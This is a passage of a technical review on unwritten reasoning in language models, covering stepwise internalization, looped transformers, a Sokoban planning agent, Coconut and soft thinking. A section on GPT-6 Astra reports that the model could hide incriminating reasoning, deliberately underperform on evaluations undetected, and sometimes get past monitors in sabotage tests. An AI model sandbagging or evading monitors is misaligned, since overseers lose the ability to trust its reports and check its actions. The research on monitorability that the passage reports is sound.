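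### How much a small model absorbed

Deng and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters:

| Digits in each number | Tokens in the full steps | Accuracy with written steps | Accuracy when trained only on answers | Accuracy after stepwise internalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
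| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

When multiplying nine-digit numbers, the model was 11 times faster without writing out the steps. It still needed a separate forward pass for each digit of the answer, so the whole multiplication didn't happen in one pass. Each pass could read the earlier digits of the answer but no written partial products.

The model couldn't learn to work with eleven-digit numbers without any written steps. With some of the steps deleted, it was right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast as with the full text. The same 12-layer model can therefore write out all, some or none of the steps, depending on when training stops.

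It isn't clear why eleven digits were too many. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of written steps needed to find one digit of the product of two N-digit numbers grows at least in proportion to N. But the proof covers idealised transformers with hard attention, where a head reads only the best-matching position. Ordinary attention can blend many positions, and Merrill and Sabharwal's limit on a single pass doesn't rule out multiplication, because multiplication belongs to TC⁰. The failure at eleven digits may therefore come from training or model size.

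Stepwise internalization worked less well on the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K set than on multiplication. Mistral 7B solved 68% of the problems with written steps, 38% when trained only on answers, and 51% after internalization. The method barely helped Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, which solved 74% with written steps, 28% when trained only on answers, and 31% after internalization.

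### Where the partial products are kept

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) analyzed a much smaller model in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* to find out what had replaced the written reasoning steps. It had two layers with four attention heads each, and after stepwise internalization it multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. An identical network trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right, and so did one with 12 layers. Two layers were evidently enough for the task, but ordinary training didn't teach the network to use them for it.

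In the successful model, the first layer collects pairs of digits and stores them at positions that the second layer reads later. For example, at the position of the second number's hundreds digit, one head reads the tens digits of both numbers, and another reads the first number's units digit and the second number's hundreds digit. When the model writes the hundreds digit of the answer, second-layer heads read from this position and from others that hold the remaining pairs. The model keeps these pairs in its key-value cache instead of writing them out. In 12 × 34, the equivalent would be to store 2 × 3 and 1 × 4 at earlier positions and read both when writing the tens digit.

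Bai and colleagues describe the stored items as partial products, but each head outputs a weighted mix of the vectors for two digits. This mix can identify the pair, though a later component presumably has to multiply the digits. A probe could also read the column total, including the carry, far more accurately from this model than from the one that failed.

Changing single digits in the question showed that the successful model's answers depended on all the digits they should, while the middle digits of the failed model's answers did not. This is good evidence that the successful model combines the right information. A more direct test of the storage would be to replace one stored pair with another and check that only the expected answer digits change.

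The written steps seem to matter mainly as a guide during training. Bai and colleagues also trained the two-layer network to predict each column total along with the answer, and it reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing a written step. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* supports this view with a proof. For tasks such as deciding whether a list contains an odd number of 1s, written steps can greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs, and a model trained to absorb the steps keeps this advantage.

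### Mathematics without written reasoning

Developers don't need to delete steps deliberately for models to get better at answering directly. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured how well models solve mathematics problems with no written reasoning, and expressed the result as a time horizon, using a method developed by METR. The method fits a curve of this form to a model's results:

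P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the problem, β determines how steeply accuracy falls as t increases, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, h was about 3.5 minutes, and it had been doubling roughly every nine months across successive models. When repeating the problem in the prompt raised a model's score, as filler tokens also can, Greenblatt used the higher score.

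Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical AIME participant, and did not time any people. If the true times were all twice the estimates, the horizon would be 7 minutes but would still double every nine months. If Claude underestimated the times for long problems more than for short ones, the true doubling time would be shorter. Correcting such errors would require timing real people on the problems.

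Even accurate human times wouldn't measure how many sequential steps a network takes. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers by hand involves 81 single-digit products and would take most people well over 3.5 minutes, yet GPT-2 Small learned to do it without written steps. People have to work through the products one at a time, while a network can compute many in parallel.

The trend suggests that models are making better use of their layers, because the depth of a forward pass has grown much more slowly than the horizon and extra depth is therefore unlikely to explain the trend. Models might have learned procedures from the worked solutions in their training data. They might also recognise more types of problem, or know more facts that shorten the work. Greenblatt's scores can't separate these explanations.

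### Silent deliberation or a trained response

When a model learns to answer without writing out its steps, it may be deliberating silently, or training may have replaced the deliberation with a direct response. Multiplication can't show which happened because the written method doesn't involve deliberation. It follows one fixed procedure and compares no options, so it fails criteria 1 and 2.

Multiplication shows that a model can still compute steps it no longer writes out. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and Deng and colleagues trained on about 808,000 examples, 1% of that number, so the model can't have memorised most of the answers. Bai and colleagues' model still holds intermediate results in a temporary store, as criterion 4 requires. But it has lost the flexibility described in criterion 5. The written steps had provided that flexibility, growing from 46 tokens to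 246 as the numbers got longer.

Suppose a model learns to choose between a tram and a bus by writing out a comparison. It writes that the tram takes 25 minutes, that the bus takes 30 including the wait, and that the tram is therefore better. If someone then deletes these steps from the training examples, the network might still compute both times and compare them. Or it might learn a rule that usually gives the same answer, such as taking the tram whenever the bus involves a long wait.

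| Criterion | Written comparison | Comparison kept in hidden states | Trained response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Represents what is not actual | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Compares several options | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. Builds new options from parts | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| 4. Temporary store | Yes, in the text | Yes | Not needed |
| 5. More steps on harder problems | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Abandons an option and returns | Yes, by writing more | Only a fixed number of times | No |

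Sloman's comparison with compiling fits the third column of the table. A compiled chess program still searches through moves, because compiling changes the form of the instructions but not what they do. Chunking in Soar can produce the case in the last column, since a new rule can keep the conclusion of a comparison without the comparison itself. The deliberation then occurred only while the rule was being formed, as in the compressed-search objection to lookahead in chess networks.

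A generalization test could distinguish a model that still compares the options from one with a trained response. Researchers would change the value of one option in a way that never occurred in training and ask for an immediate choice. For example, the prompt could state that ice has doubled all tram times today, which means the tram takes 50 minutes. A model that still compares should switch to the bus if the bus takes 30 minutes and stay with the tram if the bus takes 60. A model with a trained response might choose the tram in both cases, or avoid it in both because it has learned to react to bad news about trams.

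Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, to identify habits in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing by pairing it with illness, then check whether the rat still presses the lever when no food arrives. Rats often stop after brief training but keep pressing after long training, which suggests that practice has made the action independent of its expected result.

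A model could also fail the tram test because it can't use the new information quickly enough. Researchers should therefore check that it can immediately give the new tram time when asked only for that. The multiplication experiments included no comparable change of task. Deng and colleagues tested the models on new numbers, but only ones of the same length as those in training.

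## Looped transformers and reasoning by repeated layers

Training can teach a model to do more within its layers, but the number of layers stays the same however hard the problem is. A looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same layers several times before it outputs a token, so it can take more steps in sequence without writing more tokens or storing more parameters.

### Running the same layers again

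Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters, known as Huginn. It has entry layers P, a block of layers R that it applies r times, and exit layers C:

e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(sᵣ)

Here x is the text, e is the output of the entry layers, s is the state that each loop updates, and p gives the probabilities for the next token. The block receives e again in every loop, so the question stays available no matter how much s changes. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) calls this a "re-read" loop and distinguishes it from a "carry" loop, in which the block receives only its own previous output.

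A model with one entry layer, two looped layers and one exit layer stores four layers, but with three loops, each token passes through 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 8. Huginn stores two entry layers, four looped layers and two exit layers. With 32 loops, its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The loop gives information a second route from higher layers to lower ones, besides the written token. A token carries about 17 bits, whereas Huginn's loop passes back 5,280 numbers at every position. A second loop could solve the layer-order problem in the Tesla question by bringing the number 86 back to the layers that store information about the elements. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of benefit when they ran their small models' layers twice.

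Looping saves parameters but not computation. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains, each loop is another full pass through the block, so the time per token grows with the number of loops. A standard key-value cache also must store separate keys and values for each loop.

### Fixed and learned stopping

Modern work on looped transformers began with *Universal Transformers* (2018), by Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues. They noted that ordinary transformers often failed to copy strings longer than those in training, which recurrent networks could do easily, and proposed a transformer that applies one block repeatedly. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), they combined this design with a 2016 method by Alex Graves that lets a network learn how much computation to use on each input. Later versions often dropped Graves's method and used the same number of loops for every input.

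The difference matters for criterion 5. A model that always runs 32 loops does the same amount of sequential work for every token, like an ordinary model with 132 layers. To take more steps on harder problems, it needs a way to determine when to stop.

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with a random number of loops for each sequence, averaging about 32, so that the model would work at many depths. Huginn did not learn when to stop, so whoever runs it chooses the number of loops. The researchers also tried a simple rule that compares the next-token probabilities after successive loops and stops looping once these hardly change. Under this rule, Huginn used on average 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Its score on a test of conversation barely fell, from 5.63 to 5.56.

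Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, did train a model to stop. Their Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run the whole stack of layers up to four times. After each loop t, a small added component called an exit gate computes a probability λₜ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop n is:

F(n) = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

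The model stops at the first loop where F(n) reaches a threshold q. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for the first three loops, F is 0.2, then 0.6, then 0.84. With q = 0.5 the model stops after two loops, and with q = 0.8 after three.

The gate is hard to train because later loops usually predict better. Training therefore favours them, which improves them further, until the gate always chooses the last one. Zhu and colleagues countered this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probability over all four loops. They then trained it separately to continue only when another loop noticeably improved the prediction.

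This gate reached 66% accuracy on MMLU's general-knowledge questions with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% when the model always used four. A rule that stopped when the hidden state changed little between loops did almost as well. Most of the gate's benefit may therefore come from detecting that the state has settled, which doesn't require judging how difficult the question is.

### What looping improves

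*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest comparisons. It compares a block of k layers looped L times with the same k layers used once and with a model of kL different layers. In adding 32 three-digit numbers, one layer used once got nothing right, the same design with 12 loops scored 99.6%, and 12 different layers scored 100%.

They then trained language models with up to a billion parameters on ordinary text:

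| Layers stored | Loops | Recalling facts | Answering from a given text | Mathematics word problems | Tracking variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 | 2 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The last column covers problems such as "a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b, what is d?" A model with four layers looped six times did better on these than one with 24 different layers, but was much worse at recalling facts. A looped model has fewer parameters to store facts in, and looping doesn't make up for that. Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both store about two bits of knowledge per parameter.

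Looping may also help by making the network reuse one procedure. Saunshi and colleagues trained an ordinary 24-layer model while pushing successive groups of four layers toward similar parameters. This raised its score on the word problems from 29.3 to 36.4, although its depth and its error in predicting text were almost unchanged.

In theory, looping removes the limit that a fixed number of layers places on the shell game with five cups. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single looped layer can combine n such rearrangements if the number of loops grows with log n, and that a looped transformer can imitate T written steps with T loops. As with the proofs about written reasoning, training may not find the necessary parameters.

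The gains from extra loops get smaller in practice. Across the models of Saunshi and colleagues, accuracy followed a simple formula, where D is the effective depth and α and β depend on the task:

accuracy = α log D + β

Each doubling of the depth therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. How soon the gains stop depends on the task. Huginn solved none of the GSM8K school mathematics problems with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strict the test was about answer format. On HellaSwag's passage completions, it was close to its best after eight loops. On a set of difficult science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, but only after about 32 with 25 or more. Extra loops seem to help most when the prompt contains more information for the model to use.

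Ouro's scores fell when Zhu and colleagues ran it for more loops than it had used in training:

| Loops | MMLU, base model | Olympiad problems, reasoning model | AIME 2024, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 68.6% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 75.6% | 70.3% |
| 4 (the most in training) | 74.6% | 76.4% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 39.3% | 39.0% |

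The figures are for the 2.6-billion-parameter version. The reasoning model writes a chain of thought as well as looping, so small errors at each token may accumulate over a long solution. That could explain why it lost so much more than the base model.

These results show that looping can give a small model some of the abilities of a larger one. Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter base model scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. But a looped model can also need as much computation as a much larger one. Training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

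More recent work casts doubt on whether looping adds anything beyond depth. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Schwethelm and colleagues that found no reasoning advantage for looped models over ordinary ones of equal depth. The overview *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that looping can help models answer new kinds of multi-hop questions, though the benefit depends on where in the model the extra computation goes. For most purposes, looping seems to be a way to store a deep network in less memory.

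### Settling down or moving on

A model with 32 loops might carry out a different step of a problem in each one. It might also keep improving a single estimate until nothing changes. The state it then reaches is called a fixed point, because another loop returns the same state. *Solve the Loop* (2026) gives a formula for how fast this can happen. If y* is the fixed point, y₀ is the starting state and y_T is the state after T loops, then:

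‖y_T − y*‖ ≤ Lᵀ ‖y₀ − y*‖

L here is the factor by which the remaining distance shrinks with each loop, not the number of loops. With L = 0.5, ten loops shrink the distance to about a thousandth of its original size. The formula holds only if the starting state is close enough to a fixed point and L is below 1, and nothing guarantees this for a trained transformer.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested four models with up to 128 loops in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. The hidden states of Huginn, Parcae and a converted version of Llama quickly settled into a cycle, still changing from layer to layer but repeating the same sequence of changes in each new loop. Ouro's hidden states kept drifting.

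Each loop often resembled a complete pass through an ordinary network. The middle layers held the most useful information for answering questions, and the last layers refined the next-token prediction. In Ouro, the early layers of each loop after the first undid some of that refinement, and the later layers redid it. This looks more like going over a question several times than like working through the steps of a solution. Repetition can still be useful, as in Huginn, where probes for the right answer became much more accurate over roughly the first ten loops, then stopped improving.

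Settling also seems to determine whether a model can run for more loops than it did in training without getting worse. Blayney and colleagues trained small models that differed in how strongly the old state carried over into the next loop. Those that settled still predicted text well beyond 16 loops, the most they had used in training, while a model that didn't settle got steadily worse. Ouro's decline after four loops fits this pattern.

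Some states don't settle. When Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn a question that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", its state at the "3" kept circling through a series of values. At the word "wrong" in another prompt, the state drifted in one direction, which the model could perhaps use to count its loops. Blayney and colleagues found that such cases are rare. Geiping and colleagues also found that states took longest to settle at the key parts of a question, and wrote that the model "deliberated" more there. But slow settling isn't enough to show deliberation, because the insect's competing drives also take longer to settle when they start close together, even though they don't represent options.

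*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) says it is still contested whether looped models should learn fixed points, and argues that fixed points make them much more efficient. Once the state is near a fixed point, the end result can stand in for the whole series of loops. While the model reads a prompt, a second network trained to predict the end result can replace the loops. A similar network could compress a real search into a trained response, so replacing the loops doesn't show that they did nothing deliberative. But if a more efficient network can regularly predict the end result without looping, the order of the intermediate states probably matters less than the order of steps in a written solution.

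### Trying to read the loops

If a looped model reasons in steps, its intermediate results might be readable in successive loops. In the Tesla question, 86 should appear in an early loop and radon in a later one. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu and colleagues looked for such a sequence in Huginn by converting its hidden states into words with the logit lens, and with a "coda lens" that first passes the states through the exit layers.

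According to *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, the logit lens showed no intermediate values in Huginn, and extra loops did not make the model more accurate when it had to answer immediately. Extra loops did bring large gains on GSM8K, but in a test where Huginn wrote out its reasoning. The loops evidently helped it write better steps, and there is little sign that they replaced written steps.

A lens can also miss results that the network stores in a form other than words. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that their lens worked less well with numbers than with countries. *Loop the Loopies!* describes the evidence for a literal chain of thought inside looped models as mixed and dependent on depth. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* examines eight of these models loop by loop, but still describes what happens to their states as largely unexplored. A more decisive test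 would replace an intermediate result after one loop and check whether later loops produced the corresponding answer, as happened in ordinary models when "spider" and "ant" were swapped.

### Unwritten plans in Sokoban

Much better evidence for planning by repeated computation comes from networks that produce no text. In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to plan ahead.

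In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small recurrent network had learned to plan. The network learned from rewards, with no built-in model of where a move leads. It plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes, runs its layers three times before each move, and keeps its hidden state from one move to the next.

They first trained probes on the hidden state at each square. One predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Both were far more accurate than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the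 targets, and to work on several at once.

Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent normally reached the boxes by a short path but could also take a long one. They added the pattern of numbers for not stepping on a square to the squares on the short path, and the pattern for stepping on a square to the start of the long path. The agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In another 200 levels, similar changes made it push a box by a longer route 56% to 81% of the time. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases. The probes had therefore found plans that the agent follows.

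When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, giving it 15 more runs through its layers, the plan in its hidden state became more accurate. During training, extra thinking time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the same point as clear plans appeared in its hidden states.

Some agents give themselves this time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network walked in circles at the start of a level, and that training had rewarded this. Its hidden state predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) notes that the plan changes more quickly during such pauses, so the agent appears to use them to revise the plan.

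It is less certain that the agent evaluates its options. In one example, it planned an obvious route for a box, then switched to a longer one because the first could not work. Bush and colleagues treat this as a sign of evaluation, but they support it only with examples. The interventions changed which route the agent planned to take, without changing any record of how good the routes were. The compressed-search objection to the chess results applies less strongly to this agent, because it adapted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. This had not happened in training, so the agent wasn't just repeating stored solutions.

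The network had several advantages that a language model lacks. It played only one game, and each square of the board had its own place in the hidden state, so it could represent a plan as a map. These experiments show that repeated computation can produce a plan without words, but not that a looped language model has learned to do so.

### GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public issue in September 2026, when press reports claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), published six days after the model's release, treated the accounts of its architecture as rumours. Sheffield and colleagues quote a response to the concerns from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

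That sentence limits how many steps Astra can take between written tokens, but doesn't describe how it takes them. The blog Astral Codex Ten interprets Pachocki's argument as follows. A model with four stored layers that runs two of them three times is as deep as a model with eight separate layers. Nobody objected when developers made ordinary models deeper. If GPT-4 had 120 layers (a number the blog made up for illustration), an Astra that reached 180 by looping would be no more worrying than an ordinary model with 180.

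This is a good argument about depth, but an operator can easily increase the number of loops after training and can't add new layers. Ouro's results suggest that more loops don't always help, though a model whose state settles, such as Huginn, can at least run for longer without getting worse.

OpenAI has confirmed a separate problem, which is that Astra's reasoning is harder for people and programs to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Most of these findings come from tests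 in which the model was told to evade its monitors.

The overview doesn't mention Astra's architecture or explain the decline. Commentators have connected the decline to looping, since a model that can do more computation between tokens needs to write down less. Raschka asks whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning. Greater control over the chain of thought could also come from training, and larger models have long been able to answer more questions without writing out the steps.

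OpenAI suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra would presumably do such tasks within a few passes, so this pattern would fit any increase in what it can do without writing out its reasoning, whether the increase came from loops, extra layers or better training. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to compare models that differ only in whether they loop. OpenAI's own account establishes that monitorability declined, but the role of looping in that decline is still speculation.

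### Looping and the six criteria

| Criterion | Looped language models | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Represents what is not actual | No clear evidence from the loops | Yes, moves it has not made |
| 2. Compares several options | Not shown | Probably, in some examples |
| 3. Builds new options from parts | Not shown | Yes, routes made of single moves |
| 4. Temporary store | Yes | Yes |
| 5. More steps on harder problems | Only with a stopping rule | Yes, when it delays its first useful move |
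| 6. Abandons an option and returns | Possible, but not shown | Drops routes that fail |

Looping makes the most difference to criterion 5, which an ordinary forward pass can never meet. A model with a fixed number of loops also fails it. Ouro and Huginn have stopping rules that let them spend more loops on some tokens than on others, though Ouro can use only one to four. The rules depend on whether another loop still changes or improves the prediction. This may often reflect difficulty, but a state can also settle quickly on a wrong answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, a model could stop at "10 cents" because that answer had stopped changing.

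Whether a looped transformer meets criterion 2 depends on what the loops compute. Geiping and colleagues hope that a hidden state can explore many directions at once, where a written chain must take them in turn. The state has room for this, but their measurements track how it moves without identifying any options in it, and Lu and colleagues didn't find even the intermediate results of a single calculation with their lenses. Without evidence of at least two options and where each leads, a state that gradually settles on one answer is proto-deliberative at most.

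Looping also removes an obstacle to criterion 6, because the network can run the same layers again on a different answer. It could produce 10 cents in the first loop, find that the total would be $1.20, and try 5 cents in the next. The repeated stages that Blayney and colleagues found are equally consistent with a second attempt like this and with a model that only refines its first answer.

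## Carrying unwritten thoughts from one token to the next

A looped transformer can repeat its layers many times for one token. In the usual design, the result of the last loop can reach the first loop at the next token only if the model writes it down, but other designs remove this restriction.

Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent transformers by two properties. The first is whether information travels back down through the layers, forward from one token position to the next, or both. The second is how many input tokens the model reads per recurrent step, where a recurrent step is one that must wait for the previous step even during training. A looped transformer passes information back only through the layers, and each loop processes many tokens in parallel.

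They argue that depth alone isn't enough to track a changing situation indefinitely. If a network tracks a ball hidden under one of five cups by processing one swap at a time, each update has to happen in a higher layer than the last, so a long enough game uses up all the layers, including those that looping adds. A network that passes its final hidden state to the bottom layer at the next position can use the same layers for every swap.

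### Coconut

The simplest way to pass a hidden state forward is to use it in place of a word. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought) that does this:

written step: next input = e(x), the vector for the sampled token x

continuous step: next input = h, the final hidden state at the last position

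In Coconut, a marker after the question switches the model to continuous steps. The model runs a full forward pass for each step, without sampling, until a second marker switches it back to text. In the taxonomy, Coconut passes information back through both depth and position, and takes several recurrent steps without reading a new token.

An ordinary model has never received its own final hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on worked examples, adapting Deng and colleagues' method for deleting written steps. At stage k of training, they replaced the first k written steps with k × c continuous thoughts, where c was one or two. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so training shaped the thoughts to help predict that text and didn't require them to encode the deleted steps.

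In most of the experiments the model took a fixed number of continuous steps, so it failed criterion 5. Using a small classifier to decide when to stop worked about as well as fixing the number.

### Searching several branches at once

The boldest claim about Coconut is that one continuous thought can hold several branches of a search. Suppose someone in Ashby wants to know which of Hale and Ives they can reach by one-way roads. The roads run from Ashby to Burton and Corby, Burton to Denton, Corby to Elton and Ford, Elton to Hale, and Gale to Ives.

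A written search names one town at a time. It might go to Burton and Denton, reach a dead end, return to Ashby, then try Corby. A breadth-first search follows all the roads in parallel. If v(Burton) is the vector for Burton, and so on, three continuous thoughts could hold the whole search:

h₁ = ½ v(Burton) + ½ v(Corby)

h₂ = ⅓ v(Denton) + ⅓ v(Elton) + ⅓ v(Ford)

h₃ = v(Hale)

This works if the towns' vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The dot product of h₁ with the vector for Burton or Corby is then ½, and its dot product with any other town's vector is 0. Attention can use these products to find every road that leaves either town.

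*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) gives a construction in which a two-layer transformer solves such problems in D continuous steps, where D is the graph's diameter, the greatest number of roads on any shortest route. The best method known for a fixed-depth transformer with written steps needs on the order of n² steps for n towns. With 1,000 towns and a diameter of 10, that is ten continuous steps compared with on the order of a million written ones. Whether written reasoning needs that many steps is unproven, and the paper leaves it as an open problem. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how Coconut's training could produce such mixed states.

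Even a perfect breadth-first search would only partly meet criterion 2. It represents several possibilities at once, but it follows every road regardless of where it leads and only has to check whether it has reached Hale or Ives. To compare the branches, the network would need to give more weight to the promising ones.

Hao and colleagues think a single thought in Coconut can contain several separate branches of reasoning. They tested it on ProsQA, a set of questions about chains of made-up categories, such as whether Alex is one kind of thing or another. In one example, they made the model return to text after one thought. It gave its highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus", one of four categories that Alex belonged to. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which followed from a different one of the four. They interpret these probabilities as estimates of how likely each branch is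 to lead to the answer. However, any language model spreads probability over several words when the next word is uncertain, so the figures don't show that the thought contained separate branches.

Their own comparisons raise a further doubt:

| Training method | GSM8K school mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
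| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On ProsQA, deleting the written steps in stages accounts for nearly all the improvement, and the continuous thoughts add very little. They do help on GSM8K, where the first thought often decoded into an intermediate result of the calculation, but a model can carry a number forward without holding alternatives.

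### Which models keep several branches

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested the claim by training GPT-2 and three other pretrained models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on ProsQA using Coconut's method, then removing the continuous thoughts. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. With the logit lens, the final answer dominated from the start, before any continuous thoughts that could have searched for it. In a model that wrote out its steps, the next category in the chain dominated first, and the answer appeared only at the end.

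The pretrained models had apparently learned to find the answer in a single pass and copy it through the thoughts. This is plausible for questions with at most six steps, because a network can combine short routes into one that long in about three rounds, and even GPT-2 has 12 layers.

In small models trained from scratch, by contrast, the thoughts gave most weight to the correct next category but also a good deal to its wrong neighbours. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts from a two-layer model, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. This fall may exaggerate the importance of search. Training had taught these models to name the first item on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on, so a model without thoughts may name an item too early in the path. Still, the spread of weight over neighbours is the best evidence that a trained language model can hold several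 branches in one thought.

Depth doesn't explain the difference, since a 12-layer model trained from scratch also relied on its thoughts. Width mattered more. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two wide layers reached 96%, while one with 12 narrow layers reached only 72%. The narrow model did almost as well without its thoughts. A wider hidden state has more room for vectors that don't interfere with each other, which the road example also needs.

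The models trained from scratch solved a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not test other training methods, such as CODI, which *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes as training a model's hidden states to match those of a model that writes its steps.

### Soft thinking

Soft thinking tries to keep alternatives without any further training. In place of one sampled token, the next input is a mix of token vectors, each weighted by its probability:

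next input = Σ pᵢ e(i)

If "Rome" has a probability of 0.6 and "Italy" 0.4, the next pass receives 60% of one vector and 40% of the other.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with three reasoning models of 32 billion parameters. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the models scored between 2 and 6 percentage points lower than with ordinary sampling, seemingly because they used only the most probable token in the mix. When the researchers supplied that token alone, the models' prediction for the next step was nearly identical to their prediction from the full mix. When they supplied only the second most probable token, the prediction was usually very different.

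When two tokens were mixed 60–40, traces of both continuations appeared in the first two or three layers. The continuation of the more heavily weighted token then grew stronger, and the other faded. This looks like the proto-deliberative competition found elsewhere in a forward pass.

The mix often contains little to preserve anyway. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured how evenly QwQ-32B spread its weight across candidate tokens and found an average entropy of 0.18, about the same as two tokens at 96% and 4%. When the weight was spread more evenly, the candidates tended to be prepositions or punctuation marks, and a mix of "(" and "{" doesn't represent two plans.

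Models also lose mixtures that are more even and meaningful. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, built vectors from things with obvious colours, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked what colour the result was. A model that preserved this mixture would have given red a probability of 50%. Averaged over several such triples, the first component's colour received 99.5%. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly preserved mixture and 0 means an all-or-nothing switch at the halfway point, the smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 0.63 and the largest 0.13. Untrained networks of the same designs scored 0.82 and 0.61, so training causes much of the loss.

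Better layers alone wouldn't solve the problem. Backour shows that feeding the probabilities back can destroy a mixture even if the layers preserve it perfectly. Let w be the weight on option A, with the rest on option B, and let u = 2w − 1. In the simplest case, each step changes u as follows:

new u = tanh(L × u / 2)

L measures how differently the two options rank the words that could come next. If L is above 2, small leads grow. With L = 4, a weight of 55% on A becomes 60%, 69%, 82%, 93% and then 97% in five steps. If L is below 2, every mixture drifts towards 50–50, and the information about which option was ahead is lost. In two pretrained models, L was mostly above 2. In the example, A wins because it started with a small lead, and the formula doesn't account for whether A gives a better result.

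### Full-bandwidth transformers

A model can pass its hidden state forward and still write a token at every step. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the two:

next input = (W₁ h) × σ(W₂ e(x))

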